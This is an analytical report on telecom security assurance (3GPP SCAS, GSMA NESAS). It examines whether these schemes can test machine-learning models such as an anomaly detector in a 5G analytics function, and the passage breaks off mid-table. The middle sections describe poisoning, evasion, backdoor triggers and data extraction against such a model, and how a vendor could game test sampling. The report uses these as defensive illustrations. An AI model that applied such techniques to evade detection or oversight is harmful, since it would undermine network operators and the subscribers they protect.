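# Security assurance and certification of machine-learning products in telecoms

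## How telecoms equipment is tested and certified for security

A mobile network has two main parts: base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and a core network, which checks who each subscriber is, tracks each phone's location and carries its traffic to the internet. Network operators buy most of this equipment from a few vendors, including Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Samsung and ZTE. An operator that buys a base station cannot easily inspect its internals, so it needs security assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that the product meets its security requirements. Those grounds can come from testing the product, auditing how the vendor develops it, or both. Certification is a further step, in which an authorised body formally declares that a product or process met specified requirements when it was assessed.

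SA3, the security working group of the mobile standards body 3GPP, writes the security tests for mobile network equipment. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), under which laboratories run the tests and auditors examine vendors.

In 2020 a survey of machine learning in 5G noted that no such tests existed for machine-learning products. It suggested extending the telecoms method to data sources (the devices, network functions, logs and suppliers whose data trains or feeds a model) and to ML implementations (the model together with the software that trains, stores, distributes and runs it). Whether the method can cover these depends on what it requires of a product and, even more, of a test.

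### From threat to test case

3GPP calls its approach the Security Assurance Methodology (SECAM). ETSI's *Security Assurance Methodology (SCAS) for 3GPP network products* (2018), a European reissue of the 3GPP report that defines the method, divides the work between 3GPP and the GSMA. 3GPP writes a Security Assurance Specification (SCAS) for each class of network product, where a class includes all products that do the same job, whoever makes them. Each SCAS contains the security requirements for the class and the test cases for checking them. The GSMA sets the rules for vendors and test laboratories.

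The 5G base station, which the standards call a gNodeB or gNB, illustrates the process. SA3 starts with a technical report, TR 33.926, that describes product classes and what could go wrong with them. The edition published as ETSI's *Security Assurance Specification (SCAS) threats and critical assets* (2024) first models a generic network product as a set of 3GPP functions plus other functions, an operating system, hardware and interfaces. It then lists the assets worth protecting and the threats, which it groups under six headings: spoofing identity, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Most of the threats are mundane, such as default accounts, weak password policies, log tampering, poor key generation and unnecessary services left running. Annexes add the assets and threats specific to each product class.

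FS.50, the part of GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025) that sets the rules for SCAS writers, reprints some of the gNB entries as an example. The gNB's assets include subscribers' identities and keys, their traffic, and the base station's own software. One threat is that the gNB sends its control messages unencrypted, so an attacker who intercepts them can read identities and key material. SCAS writers must consider attackers both inside and outside the product's operating environment, and must assume that attackers have more than basic skill and resources, but less than the highest level.

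SA3 derives requirements from the threats. Some require a security function, such as encryption. Hardening requirements prohibit or restrict something, such as an insecure service. A third group specifies where testers must look for vulnerabilities. Requirements that apply to many kinds of product go into a general catalogue, TS 33.117, and those specific to one class go into that class's own SCAS. An overview by the chair of SA3, *SCAS* (Nair, 2024), listed twenty of these class-specific documents alongside the general catalogue. One of them, TS 33.521, covers the core network function that handles analytics.

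TS 33.511, the SCAS for the gNB, includes the following test to address the threat of readable control messages. The test concerns RRC signalling, the messages a base station and a phone use to set up and manage their radio connection.

| Part of the test case | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The gNB must support encryption of RRC signalling over the radio link. |
| Purpose | To verify that RRC signalling between phone and gNB is confidential. |
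| Preconditions | The gNB operates in a real or emulated network. The phone may be a simulation. The tester can capture messages on the radio link or at the phone. |
| Steps | 1. The phone sends a registration request to the core network. 2. The core network sends the gNB a key and the phone's security capabilities. 3. The gNB selects an algorithm and sends the phone a command to start security. 4. The phone confirms. |
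| Expected result | Control messages that the gNB sends to the phone after the command are in cipher. |
| Evidence | Whatever suits the interface, for example a screenshot of the result. |

A tester who has captured the messages can see whether they are readable, and the result should be the same for any phone on any day. The test is also modest, since it covers one registration by one phone and a screenshot is enough proof. SECAM as a whole is similarly modest. Beyond checks of this kind, the 2018 report provides for basic vulnerability testing, in which testers run free or commercial security tools against the product's external interfaces, but it excludes deeper vulnerability analysis.

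### What makes a test acceptable

Under the GSMA's FS.50, every requirement in a candidate SCAS must be specific enough to test whether a product fulfils it, and must have at least one test. A test may not add to the requirement it checks. Each test case must specify the product's initial state, the tester's preconditions, the steps, the expected results, and the format of the evidence. The outcome must be an unambiguous pass or fail. Above all, a third party must be able to repeat the test on the same product and verify the result. The GSMA's NESAS Group can reject a candidate SCAS that doesn't meet these rules or send it back for improvement.

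ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, also requires repeatability. It is a general standard, which a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water may well follow too. The GSMA chose it for NESAS so that accredited laboratories "have the capabilities to perform the required tasks" (GSMA, *NESAS Security Test Laboratory Accreditation*, 2021). Before the GSMA recognises a laboratory, an accreditation body must assess its competence for NESAS work specifically.

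The vendor chooses and hires the testing laboratory, and an operator on another continent may rely on the report without ever dealing with the testers. Requiring repeatable tests makes it riskier for a vendor to look for a lenient laboratory, because any other laboratory could rerun the tests and get a different result.

The early specifications did not always meet the standard. Slides from GSMA's *Joint SA3 LT + NESASG LT Meeting on SCAS Improvement* (2023) record that laboratories, regulators and members of the NESAS Group all saw room for improvement. The GSMA wanted consistent terms, clearer preconditions and expected results, and a definition of phrases such as "state-of-the-art". It also wanted better guidance on vulnerability testing, since a tester who "blindly" runs a scanner may miss known flaws in components that the scanner does not recognise. It was partly motivated by concern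 that regulators might write their own tests if the industry's were poor. The first version of FS.50 followed in July 2023.

The public results contain one apparent case of repeated evaluation. GSMA lists seven ZTE core network functions twice, with the same version numbers. The Security Research Institute of CAICT, a Chinese government-affiliated research academy, evaluated them between January and March 2021, and Palindrome Technologies evaluated them again that May. The list does not include a reason for the second evaluation.

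### The audit and the laboratory

The GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (NESAS, 2025) starts with the vendor, because testing one version of a product reveals little about whether the vendor will fix flaws found later. Under FS.13, the framework part of the scheme, the vendor defines how it designs, builds, tests, releases and maintains its products, and signs a claim that these processes meet the GSMA's requirements. An independent audit team then reviews the documents and usually visits the site. If the vendor fails any requirement, the whole audit result is non-compliant, and its products cannot go on to laboratory testing.

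In one such audit, from 5 to 9 May 2025, the security firm atsec examined the Ericsson unit responsible for five packet core product lines (GSMA, 2025). In an earlier Ericsson audit, the auditors checked off items including version control, change tracking, staff education, a process for remedying vulnerabilities, and the management of third-party components throughout their life (GSMA, 2024). GSMA's summaries of these audits are public, but each full audit report goes to the scheme's owner, and the vendor decides which other interested parties may see it.

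Next, the vendor gives its chosen laboratory the product and evidence that it was built by the audited processes. The laboratory evaluates the evidence, then runs the tests from every SCAS that applies to the product's functions and records the results in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. The GSMA considers the report meaningful to an operator only if it covers both the evidence evaluation and the tests, because the tests assess only the product and the earlier audit assesses only the vendor's processes.

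The same firm can be both auditor and laboratory. For example, atsec audited Huawei's development process for iMaster MAE, a network management product, in September 2023, and atsec's laboratory evaluated a release of the product in February 2024.

### What an operator learns from the result

An operator choosing equipment can ask the vendor for the evaluation report, which shows that a named release, in the configuration tested, met a common baseline and that the vendor followed audited processes in building it. Operators then don't each have to run their own tests, and the vendor avoids a string of near-identical audits. An evaluation covers only one release, so each new release needs its own. Atsec's laboratory evaluated three releases of Ericsson's BB6648 baseband unit between July 2023 and May 2024.

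The GSMA acknowledges in FS.13 that nobody can guarantee, even through NESAS, that network equipment is free of undocumented functionality such as malware or a backdoor. The scheme does not cover end-to-end security, or security between products that have to work together. Operators are responsible for configuring and running their networks and for maintaining the equipment after delivery. National authorities and individual operators can set additional requirements.

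According to GSMA's website, NESAS "does not accredit or certify equipment vendors or their products"; only the laboratories are accredited. 3GPP also left product certification out of SECAM, but did not rule out others adding it. Some governments have since added certification, using the same tests as a basis. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, for example, runs a national certification scheme based on NESAS.

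The system is small. In August 2026 GSMA's public table listed 58 product evaluations, dating from January 2020 to May 2024. Huawei had 27, ZTE 16, Ericsson eight, Nokia six and Samsung one. The table is out of date. In November 2026 *Telecommunication Industry*, a web page by the laboratory atsec, listed six more evaluations, the latest from May 2026, bringing the public total to at least 64. More than half of these 64 date from 2020 and 2021. The GSMA table mostly lists base stations and the main core functions, while atsec's page lists base station equipment and network management products. No entry on either names an analytics function.

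Laboratories are even scarcer, and GSMA listed only four authorised ones in November 2025. Two had the SCAS for the analytics function in their scope, but one of these was listed with an accreditation expiry date of September 2024. Either its accreditation had lapsed or nobody had updated the page. Going by the listing, only one laboratory with current accreditation could test analytics products against the SCAS.

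There are also few auditors. NCC Group (2026) said it was one of only two global auditors when it was appointed in 2022, and announced in June 2026 that it had renewed the role. A process audit is valid for two years. In July 2024, GSMA's *NESAS Results* listed nine current audits, all by atsec. One of them, of Samsung's development process, covered an analytics product line.

### A model that flags abnormal devices

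Programmers write the rules in conventional network software, whereas in machine learning a training program derives them from examples. The training program adjusts a set of internal numbers, anywhere from a few hundred to many billions, until the outputs fit a large body of past data well. The result is a model, a program that turns input data into a prediction or a decision. Engineers then run the model on live data that was not in the training set. Nobody has written down the rules the model applies, and in larger models they are hard to work out from the numbers.

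In a 5G core network, such models can be used in the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which collects data from the rest of the network and produces analytics for the operator and for other functions. A vendor might sell an NWDAF with a model that flags devices behaving abnormally, trained on several months of records of how often each device registers, where it is, how many connections it opens, how much data it sends and to which addresses. In these records, a smart water meter never moves, and it connects once a night to send a few hundred bytes to a single server. If malware takes over the meter and it begins contacting hundreds of addresses an hour, the model should give it a high abnormality score, and the operator can then restrict it or cut it off. The model will miss some hijacked meters and flag some uncompromised ones, perhaps because a technician has driven a batch of them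 across town.

An attacker can make such a model fail in several ways. One is poisoning, or tampering with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Someone who already controls a few thousand meters could have them send slightly more traffic every week during the months in which the vendor gathers its data. The model would then learn to treat the attacker's traffic as normal.

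In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a model already in use, without interfering with its training. A hijacked meter might contact four addresses a night instead of hundreds an hour, and do so only when meters usually report. An attacker who can see which patterns are blocked can keep trying new ones until one gets through.

In machine learning, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker might plant it by poisoning the training data, or by altering the model directly at the vendor or along the supply chain. For example, a model might flag hijacked meters correctly in every ordinary test, but if a device registers three times at particular intervals, the model scores it as normal whatever it does next. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it.

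In data extraction, the attacker tries to recover the training records, or facts about them, by querying the model many times or studying a stolen copy. The NWDAF's records describe subscribers' movements and habits, so even partial success could reveal whether a particular person's phone was in the data or where it usually was at night.

None of these attacks requires a flaw in the surrounding software. An NWDAF could encrypt every interface, run no unnecessary services and have no default passwords, yet still contain a model that an attacker had poisoned before the vendor shipped it.

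## What telecoms specifications require of machine learning, and what they leave out

*Machine Learning Threatens 5G Security* (2020), by Suomalainen, Juhola and colleagues at the Finnish research centre VTT and at Nokia, examines 21 uses of machine learning in 5G and the attacks each is vulnerable to. It divides the threats into five groups. One is denial of detection, in which an attacker keeps a model from raising an alarm, for example when the model that detects abnormal devices scores a hijacked water meter as normal.

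Near its end, the survey discussed how an operator could know whether an ML component deserved trust. It described this as hard to measure, partly because an attacker may fool a model without anyone noticing. It suggested that 3GPP's approach to testing equipment "might be applicable for verifying data sources and ML implementations", and noted that no assurance specifications yet existed for ML products. It covered this idea in four sentences and did not work out what such a specification would contain.

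Their statement, read literally, was out of date within eight months. In June 2021 3GPP approved TS 33.521, the SCAS for the NWDAF, the core function that would host the abnormal-device model. Since then a laboratory has been able to test an analytics product, including its trained models, against a published specification, but those tests may not reveal anything about the models.

### What a laboratory tests in an analytics function

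The Release 18 edition, published as ETSI's *5G; 5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024), has only three pages of requirements, with fourteen substantive clauses. Twelve of these add nothing to TS 33.117, the general catalogue, so for those the tester runs the same tests as on any other network function.

| Clause | Tests specific to the NWDAF | What the clause concerns |
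|---|---|---|
| Protecting data: general rules | None | Data handling |
| Confidential internal data | None | Data handling |
| Data in storage | None | Data handling |
| Data in transfer | None | Data handling and interfaces |
| Logging access to personal data | None | Data handling |
| Data masking when analytics combine personal data | Retrieve results and look for a subscriber's permanent identifier | Data handling |
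| Technical baseline | None | Platform |
| Operating systems | None | Platform |
| Web servers | None | Platform and interfaces |
| Network devices | None | Platform and interfaces |
| Functions in the service-based core | None | Interfaces |
| Port scanning | None | Interfaces |
| Vulnerability scanning | None | Platform and interfaces |
| Robustness and fuzz testing | General tests, applied to three named protocols | Interfaces |

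No clause concerns what a model has learned. The general tests are still of some use, because a model is stored as a file and sent over network connections. A tester could reasonably treat the file as sensitive data, and the rules on storage and transfer would then make it harder to steal or replace. But those rules would protect a poisoned model in the same way as a sound one.

The data masking clause comes closest to addressing analytics. An NWDAF combines data from phones, network functions and management systems, and the combination can reveal more about a person than any one source does. The person running the analysis may have no right to know what it reveals about a particular subscriber. The specification therefore requires "applicable measures", such as masking, against this risk.

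The test is much narrower than the requirement. The vendor supplies instructions for creating an account that can read analytics results, and the tester creates one, retrieves some results and checks that they do not reveal the subscriber's permanent identifier. A screenshot is enough evidence. A product could pass even if its results showed that a device under a temporary label spent every night at one address and every weekday at another, from which a neighbour could identify the owner. The preconditions require a list of private information based on local policy and regulation, but the expected result mentions only the permanent identifier.

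In fuzz testing, a tool sends a product many malformed messages to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. For the NWDAF, the specification names the interface through which other functions request analytics and three protocols used on it (TCP, HTTP/2 and JSON). It leaves open the possibility that other interfaces may need fuzz testing too. Fuzz testing is useful for checking the software that reads the messages, but it would not expose evasion, because a hijacked meter that contacts four addresses a night sends nothing malformed. Other core functions record the meter's traffic correctly and report it to the NWDAF in valid messages, and the model then gives the wrong score in a valid reply.

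An NWDAF with a backdoored abnormal-device model could therefore pass every test in the specification.

The specification has changed little since 2021. SA3 clarified the masking clause in September 2021, in 2022 deleted a case about finding the network function that serves a given phone, and in 2023 added the fuzz testing protocols. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), which records the decisions of SA3's February 2026 meeting in Goa, lists a further change that followed comments from the GSMA's NESAS Group. This change updates the masking requirement and its test and adds more protocols to the fuzz testing, but neither part concerns models. The meeting left the final text for approval by email.

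### Threats that SA3 studied and rules that followed

SA3 has examined machine learning in more depth than its test specifications show. It usually begins a new subject with a study, which ends in a technical report. 3GPP's drafting rules do not allow technical reports to use "shall" and "shall not", the words that mark an obligation. Nobody has to address a threat described in a report until SA3 opens a follow-up work item and writes a requirement into a specification.

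3GPP issues its specifications in numbered releases. Between Releases 17 and 20, SA3 opened at least seven studies of machine learning or of the network automation that relies on it. TR 33.866, from Release 17, covered tampered input data, among other topics. Tampering with the abnormal-device model's input data is poisoning if it happens during training and can amount to evasion if it happens when the model is in use. TR 33.738, from Release 18, covered the storage and sharing of trained models, which unauthorized parties could copy or alter.

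Both studies led to follow-up work. The main 5G security specification, TS 33.501, now has binding rules on which functions may obtain data for analytics and which may retrieve a model. These authorisation rules help against an intruder who tries to fetch the model from its store, but they do less against the attacker who controls a few thousand water meters. Because each meter has a valid subscription and authorised functions report its traffic, the poisoned records can reach the training data without breaking a rule.

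TS 33.521 has no test in which the laboratory feeds tampered records to an NWDAF and observes the effect on its analytics. It also has no specific test for model retrieval, although TS 33.501 has rules on this and a pass or fail would be easy to define. The NWDAF would pass if it refused an unauthorised function's request for the model. The general tests of access between core functions may cover part of this.

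Two other Release 18 studies, on AI-based services and on machine learning in the radio access network, did not lead to work items of their own, but a Release 19 study of AI support in the core network did.

### What SA3 took up in Release 20

SA3 has two separate studies of AI security in Release 20, the current release. One concerns models that run on the phone. 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2026), the summary sent to the plenary, describes the subject as "standardized data transfer for UE-side model training", where UE means the user's phone or other device. The issues it lists are checking that the user has consented to data collection, authenticating and authorising the connection between the phone and the function that collects the data, and protecting the data in transit.

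The other study deals with AIMLE, a set of services that help applications use machine learning over the network. It aims to examine authentication and authorisation for these services, according to 3GPP's *Presentation of TR 33.786 to SA plenary* (2026). If both studies fully succeeded, operators could be confident about who sent the training data, whether the user agreed and whether anyone altered it in transit, but not about whether the data was true when it left the device.

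Companies in 3GPP have struggled to agree even on user consent. RAN2, the 3GPP group responsible for radio protocols, asked SA3 about users' consent to the collection of data on their phones for training models in the network. Apple, Ericsson and ZTE each drafted a reply for the Goa meeting. The chair found no consensus among the companies, and 3GPP recorded the question and all the draft replies as "noted", meaning the meeting received them without approving anything. Orange objected even to sending a reply that reported the disagreement.

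Alongside the AI studies, SA3 had five items on security assurance in Release 20:

- updates to the existing SCAS documents for 5G-Advanced, the later releases of 5G;
- a SCAS for very small base stations, of the kind used in homes and offices;
- a SCAS for the security gateway that connects these base stations to the core;
- a SCAS for the core function of CAPIF, the framework through which outside applications call on the network;
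- a study of how to test products built from containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run.

None of the five is about machine learning, but the container study is relevant because containers are a way of building products and can appear in any product class. In February, SA3 was drafting tests for it, including one on whether a product takes its container images from a trusted store. A specification for ML implementations would also apply across product classes, and the container study shows that SA3's practice of writing one SCAS per network function does not rule this out.

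Judging by SA3's pace, an ML specification is very unlikely to have appeared later in 2026. In February the CAPIF document, which had a work item and willing authors, had only reached an outline and its first test cases. A specification for machine learning had no work item, so it would have had to go from nothing to final approval in ten months to be in force by December.

### The missing AI chapter in the 6G study

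The design of 6G gives SA3 a chance to include machine learning from the start. Ericsson's account of SA3's work on 6G lists AI security among the topics, along with zero trust and quantum-resistant encryption. SA3's study, TR 33.801-01, consists of "security areas", each meant to collect the threats and possible requirements for one part of the system.

Companies had already put forward an AI/ML area at 3GPP's 124th SA3 meeting, two numbered meetings before the one in Goa. The proposed area would have covered AI that runs the network and networks that serve AI applications. In Goa, delegates merged six proposals into one. Fourteen organisations signed it, including Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, ZTE and the three large Chinese operators.

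The text they agreed on, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), is nearly empty. It defines the area as the security and privacy of whatever AI mechanisms two other 6G reports define. The sections for threats and potential requirements are still blank. According to a note, the area "follows the scope and progress of AI/ML aspects in 6G systems". 3GPP did not approve the text, recording the decision as "noted" without giving a reason.

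The meeting also did not approve a proposal on the security and privacy of the 6G data framework, which Apple, Samsung, China Mobile and others supported. That work might have included rules on data sources. The meeting approved a new area on collecting data for security monitoring, with backing from AT&T, Deutsche Telekom, Ericsson, the US National Security Agency and others. The table of contents of the February draft, 3GPP (2026), also lists specific problems in the radio network, such as the security of certain control messages and of moving between base stations. SA3 was therefore able to add subjects to the study at this stage, but it could not agree on AI.

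SA1, the 3GPP group that sets service requirements, finished its 6G study, and the plenary approved the report in March 2026. Slides from 3GPP (2026) describe AI as one of the "most heated topics". After the study, SA1 began writing the binding requirements, according to *Agent in 6G* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026), a draft submitted in July to the IETF, an internet standards body. SA1's working draft had six functional requirements for AI, which were still under discussion.

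SA2, the architecture group, was considering AI agents, programs that receive a goal and choose the steps to reach it. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* reports that two rival approaches went forward at SA2's May 2026 meeting. One would add agent-based functions to the core. These would fulfil requests from users or applications by calling existing network functions as tools.

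This would make errors by a model like the abnormal-device detector more serious. Today its score might go to an engineer or to a function with fixed rules. An agent could read the score, decide that a batch of meters was hijacked and disconnect them, without a person or a fixed rule in between. Shuang and Menghan describe a large number of candidate solutions for AI in SA2's study. The architecture was still open, so SA3 had no settled agent function to write a SCAS for.

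*What SA#112 decided*, an online digest of 3GPP's June 2026 plenary, describes a new work item for an AI-based speech codec, which compresses speech so that it can travel over a slow satellite link. The delegates argued longest over the data needed to train the codec. They approved the work item but left the data question open, and asked the chair to inform 3GPP's governing partners about the legal requirements. The dispute was over 3GPP's own role and legal duties, and the digest does not mention poisoning. But a body that develops a trained model has to decide where the training data comes from, which 3GPP had not had to do for the NWDAF.

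### Possible counterexamples outside SA3

Other telecoms bodies have published documents on AI. One of these would disprove the 2020 statement only if it covered security, contained tests that a laboratory could run, and had some binding force on ML products.

ETSI TR 104 051 covers the security aspects of using AI in telecoms. It comes from ETSI's technical committee on securing AI, which is separate from 3GPP. As a technical report, it is informative and sets no requirements for a vendor to meet or fail.

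The O-RAN Alliance is an industry body that specifies open interfaces within the radio access network, so that operators can combine parts from different vendors. Its design includes a controller that runs applications from several suppliers, many of which use trained models. The Alliance publishes security tests for its components and a threat analysis that includes poisoned training data and altered models. Listing a threat in the analysis does not create a binding requirement, and the Alliance's specifications apply only to companies that choose to follow them. The specifications also cover only the radio network, so even a full set of O-RAN tests for machine learning would not cover a model in a core network's NWDAF.

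Study Group 17 is the security group of ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes two technical reports on AI security, one of them a standardisation strategy, that the group planned to publish after its December 2025 meeting. The reports were meant to lead to new work items. ITU's *LS/i on SG17 new work item X.sr-taimas* (2026) announces an item already under way, which will set security requirements for systems of several AI agents running on terminals. That makes it more relevant to phones than to the core network.

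Study Group 17 is also working on security for AI agents more generally. On 30 July 2026 it approved a letter about this work to 3GPP's three plenary groups, ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), in which it also invited them to a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. ITU-T recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The requirements are still in preparation, so laboratories cannot yet test products against them.

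India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, issued a standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems in 2023, and later one for assessing their robustness in telecom networks. Both are voluntary, and both provide a procedure for examining how a trained model behaves, which TS 33.521 does not.

The fairness standard is not about security, since a model may unfairly flag one group of customers' devices too often without anyone having attacked it. Robustness is more relevant, because a model that keeps working when its inputs are noisy or unusual may also be harder to evade. However, an attacker searches for changes that evade the model rather than altering inputs at random. A good robustness rating for the abnormal-device model would be useful evidence, but it would not show whether the model had a backdoor.

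None of these documents meets all three conditions for an NWDAF, so the 2020 statement needs only a modest correction. Telecoms now has a security assurance specification for a product that may contain machine learning, and voluntary standards for assessing some qualities of models, but no binding security test of the model in that product.

### Why the gap has lasted

One cause, judging by SA3's records, is that security work waits for architecture work. At Goa, when vivo proposed a correction to bring the AI/ML text into line, Nokia replied, "SA2 needs to align everything before we do it." Orange wanted to wait for SA2 on the security of communication between phones and the 6G core, and called another 6G proposal premature because "We don't even have an architecture". The scope of the proposed AI area included the same dependence. Waiting makes some sense, because SA3 could otherwise waste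 months protecting a function that SA2 then drops.

Waiting for SA2 cannot fully explain the gap, because the NWDAF's architecture was settled enough in 2021 for SA3 to write a SCAS for it, and five years later that SCAS still has no test of a model. Another cause is how SA3 derives its tests. According to ETSI's text, NWDAF requirements come from security functions that other 3GPP specifications already require and from threats to the NWDAF listed in TR 33.926. If neither source covers poisoned data or backdoors, SA3 has nothing to turn into a test. In February 2026 SA3 was preparing to add new threats to TR 33.926 for three other functions, and the title of that change does not mention the NWDAF.

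3GPP probably leaves models to vendors because its purpose is to make equipment from different companies work together, although none of these documents gives this reason. A phone made by one company has to understand a base station made by another, so the messages between them must be standard. Two vendors' abnormal-device models can be entirely different inside, as long as each accepts data and returns scores in the agreed form. Vendors also compete on how well their models work and have little reason to disclose them. The subjects of SA3's AI studies fit this explanation, since consent, authorisation and transfer all concern what passes between parties. The speech codec fits it too, because the two ends of a call presumably need compatible models, so 3GPP could not leave the model to each vendor.

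A SCAS needs members who will propose it, draft the tests and get the others to agree. Rakuten Mobile, an operator, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security are doing this for CAPIF, but the Goa agenda lists no such group for machine learning. Weak demand is a more plausible reason than vendors' reluctance to write tests for their own models, since Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE all signed the proposal for an AI area. The public NESAS evaluations include no analytics function, so operators and regulators have given SA3 little visible sign that they want a test of the models inside one.

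In the following table, "tested" means a laboratory evaluating an NWDAF under NESAS would check the item. The SA3 entries are as of February 2026.

| Matter | Where telecoms documents deal with it | Status for a model in an NWDAF |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed messages, open ports, known software flaws | TS 33.521 and TS 33.117 | Tested |
| Secure storage and transfer of data | TS 33.117 | Tested in general; no test specific to models |
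| Permanent identifiers in analytics results | TS 33.521 | Tested |
| Personal facts revealed by combining data | TS 33.521 | Required, but the test looks only for the identifier |
| Which functions may obtain data or retrieve a model | TR 33.738, then TS 33.501 | Binding; no test specific to the NWDAF |
| Consent and secure transfer for training data from phones | TR 33.785 | Studied in Release 20; concerns models on phones |
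| Poisoned or otherwise tampered data | TR 33.866; O-RAN's threat analysis | Named as a threat; not tested |
| Evasion by well-formed inputs | TR 33.866 in part; India's robustness standard in part | Not tested; voluntary assessment possible |
| Backdoors in a model | O-RAN's threat analysis, as altered models | Not tested |
| Extraction of training records from a model | No test in TS 33.521 | Not tested |
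| Fairness of a model's decisions | India's fairness standard | Voluntary; not a security matter |
| AI agents in the 6G core | SA2's architecture study; ITU-T's programme on agents | Architecture undecided in May 2026; no SCAS |

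## Why a trained model does not fit the existing tests, and what would be certified instead

If SA3 opened a work item for the abnormal-device model, it would start from the template used for the base station's encryption test, but would get stuck when writing the expected result.

### No written rule for the right output

The standard specifies the expected result of the encryption test, but no standard has a rule that gives the expected result for every traffic pattern a device might produce. If engineers could write such a rule, the vendor would program it instead of using machine learning.

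*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in aircraft, trains and cars. Its working group included specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway SNCF. One of the seven main challenges they identify is "specifiability", the difficulty of stating what the component should do. They excluded cybersecurity and considered only models that finish learning before they enter service, so the difficulty arises even with a fixed model that nobody is attacking.

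They also separate three sources of error in a trained model. The kind of model the engineers chose may be unable to represent the true pattern. The training data are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive. And the training program may not find the best internal numbers for those data. Any of these can make a detector miss a hijacked meter even when the code has no programming mistakes, so a tester who read all the code might find nothing to report.

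Testers can work around the missing rule by using examples whose answers they know by other means. For example, a laboratory could hijack some meters in a test network, record their traffic and label it as hijacked. This establishes the right answer only for those meters. Other labels depend on policy. When a technician drives a batch of meters across town, one operator may want an alarm and another may not, and a specification would have to choose between them or leave such cases out.

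### Error rates and pass marks

A base station that encrypts one phone's messages will almost certainly encrypt the next phone's, because the same code handles both. But a model that flags one hijacked meter may miss another whose traffic is slightly different, so the laboratory has to test the model on traffic from many devices and measure how often it is wrong.

A model that has stopped learning normally returns the same score each time it receives the same record, so a laboratory can repeat any single trial. *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks* (Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2024), by engineers at VIAVI, Keysight and Dell, describes "non-deterministic outcomes" as a significant challenge for telecoms testing, but that phrase can mislead. Chance affects training, where two runs on the same data can produce different models, and the choice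 of test records. The measured error rate is therefore an estimate, and the laboratory needs a rule for turning it into a pass or a fail.

The simplest case is a model that makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. This upper limit is about 0.1% after 3,000 trials without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 such trials.

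Most models will make some mistakes. Suppose the specification requires the model to detect 95% of hijacked devices, and the laboratory must be 95% confident that it does. If *r* is the share of test devices that the model detected, the lower bound on its true detection rate is approximately:

*r* − 1.645 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

The model passes if this bound is at least 95%. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution is stricter.

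| Devices detected | Observed rate | Bound by the approximation | Bound by the exact method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 388 of 400 | 97% | 95.6% | 95.2% | Pass by both |
| 387 of 400 | 96.75% | 95.3% | 94.9% | Pass by the approximation, fail by the exact method |
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 94.2% | 92.4% | Fail by both |

A detection rate of 97% is enough to pass when 400 devices are tested, but not when only 100 are. With one more missed device, whether the product passes can also depend on which formula is used, so the specification would have to name the formula, the pass mark and the sample size.

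A good product can also fail by chance when the sample is small. With 400 devices and the exact method, a model whose true detection rate is 97% would pass only about 58% of the time, because it fails if it misses more than twelve devices. With 2,000 devices, it would pass more than 99% of the time.

This complicates the rule that any laboratory must be able to repeat a test. Two laboratories that use the same records should reach the same verdict, but two that draw fresh records may disagree about a borderline model even if neither makes an error. A vendor could exploit this by testing a model repeatedly and submitting only the best result. If the model has a 5% chance of passing on each fresh sample, fourteen attempts give the vendor a slightly better than even chance of at least one pass. The scheme would therefore need a record of every attempt.

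A detection rate is also meaningless without a limit on false alarms, since a model that flags every device detects every hijacked one. Even a limit that seems strict can be too loose for a large network. If the model flags none of 3,000 normal meters, the laboratory can claim a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%. In a network with a million meters, that still allows 1,000 false alarms each time the model scores every meter.

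This arithmetic assumes the trials are independent random draws from the conditions the product will meet in use. Records of one meter on 3,000 nights are not 3,000 independent trials. Even with a well-drawn sample, the vendor can undermine the assumption by training the model on the test conditions, and an attacker can do so by choosing the model's inputs.

### Training to the test

3GPP has encountered the vendor's side of this problem in its work on radio performance. Its specifications set minimum performance levels under a limited set of conditions, on the assumption that equipment doing well under those conditions will also do well under others. *Fueling the Next Quantum Leap in Cellular Networks* (2021) warned that this assumption may fail for AI, because a vendor can train an algorithm for the conditions in the specification. Lin (2023), in *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial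 Intelligence*, goes further, saying that training can cover every condition in the standard, so the model does very well in the laboratory but may still be unreliable outside it.

A vendor can train a model to the test without intending to cheat. Real measurements are hard to obtain, and 3GPP provides detailed simulation settings instead of a standard dataset. A vendor that uses those settings to generate its training data is doing what 3GPP asks, but if the test uses the same settings, the model is tested under the same simulated conditions it was trained on.

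RAN4, the 3GPP group responsible for radio performance requirements, has taken up the problem. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025), a draft from 21 organisations including Apple, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm, calls for tests designed so that a phone cannot "pass the test but perform poorly in the field". Its generalisation test would check that a model reaches a minimum performance level in named scenarios and does not get significantly worse in others. RAN4 had not yet decided how large a drop in performance would count as significant.

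Whether a test reveals overfitting (a model fitting its training conditions too closely) depends on how the training data relate to the test data. 3GPP's radio study pairs training and test data in four ways. In the table, A and B could be two simulated environments or, for the abnormal-device model, two operators' networks.

| Arrangement | Training data | Test data | What a good result would show about the abnormal-device model |
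|---|---|---|---|
| Same scenario | A | Other records from A | It works in the network it learned from |
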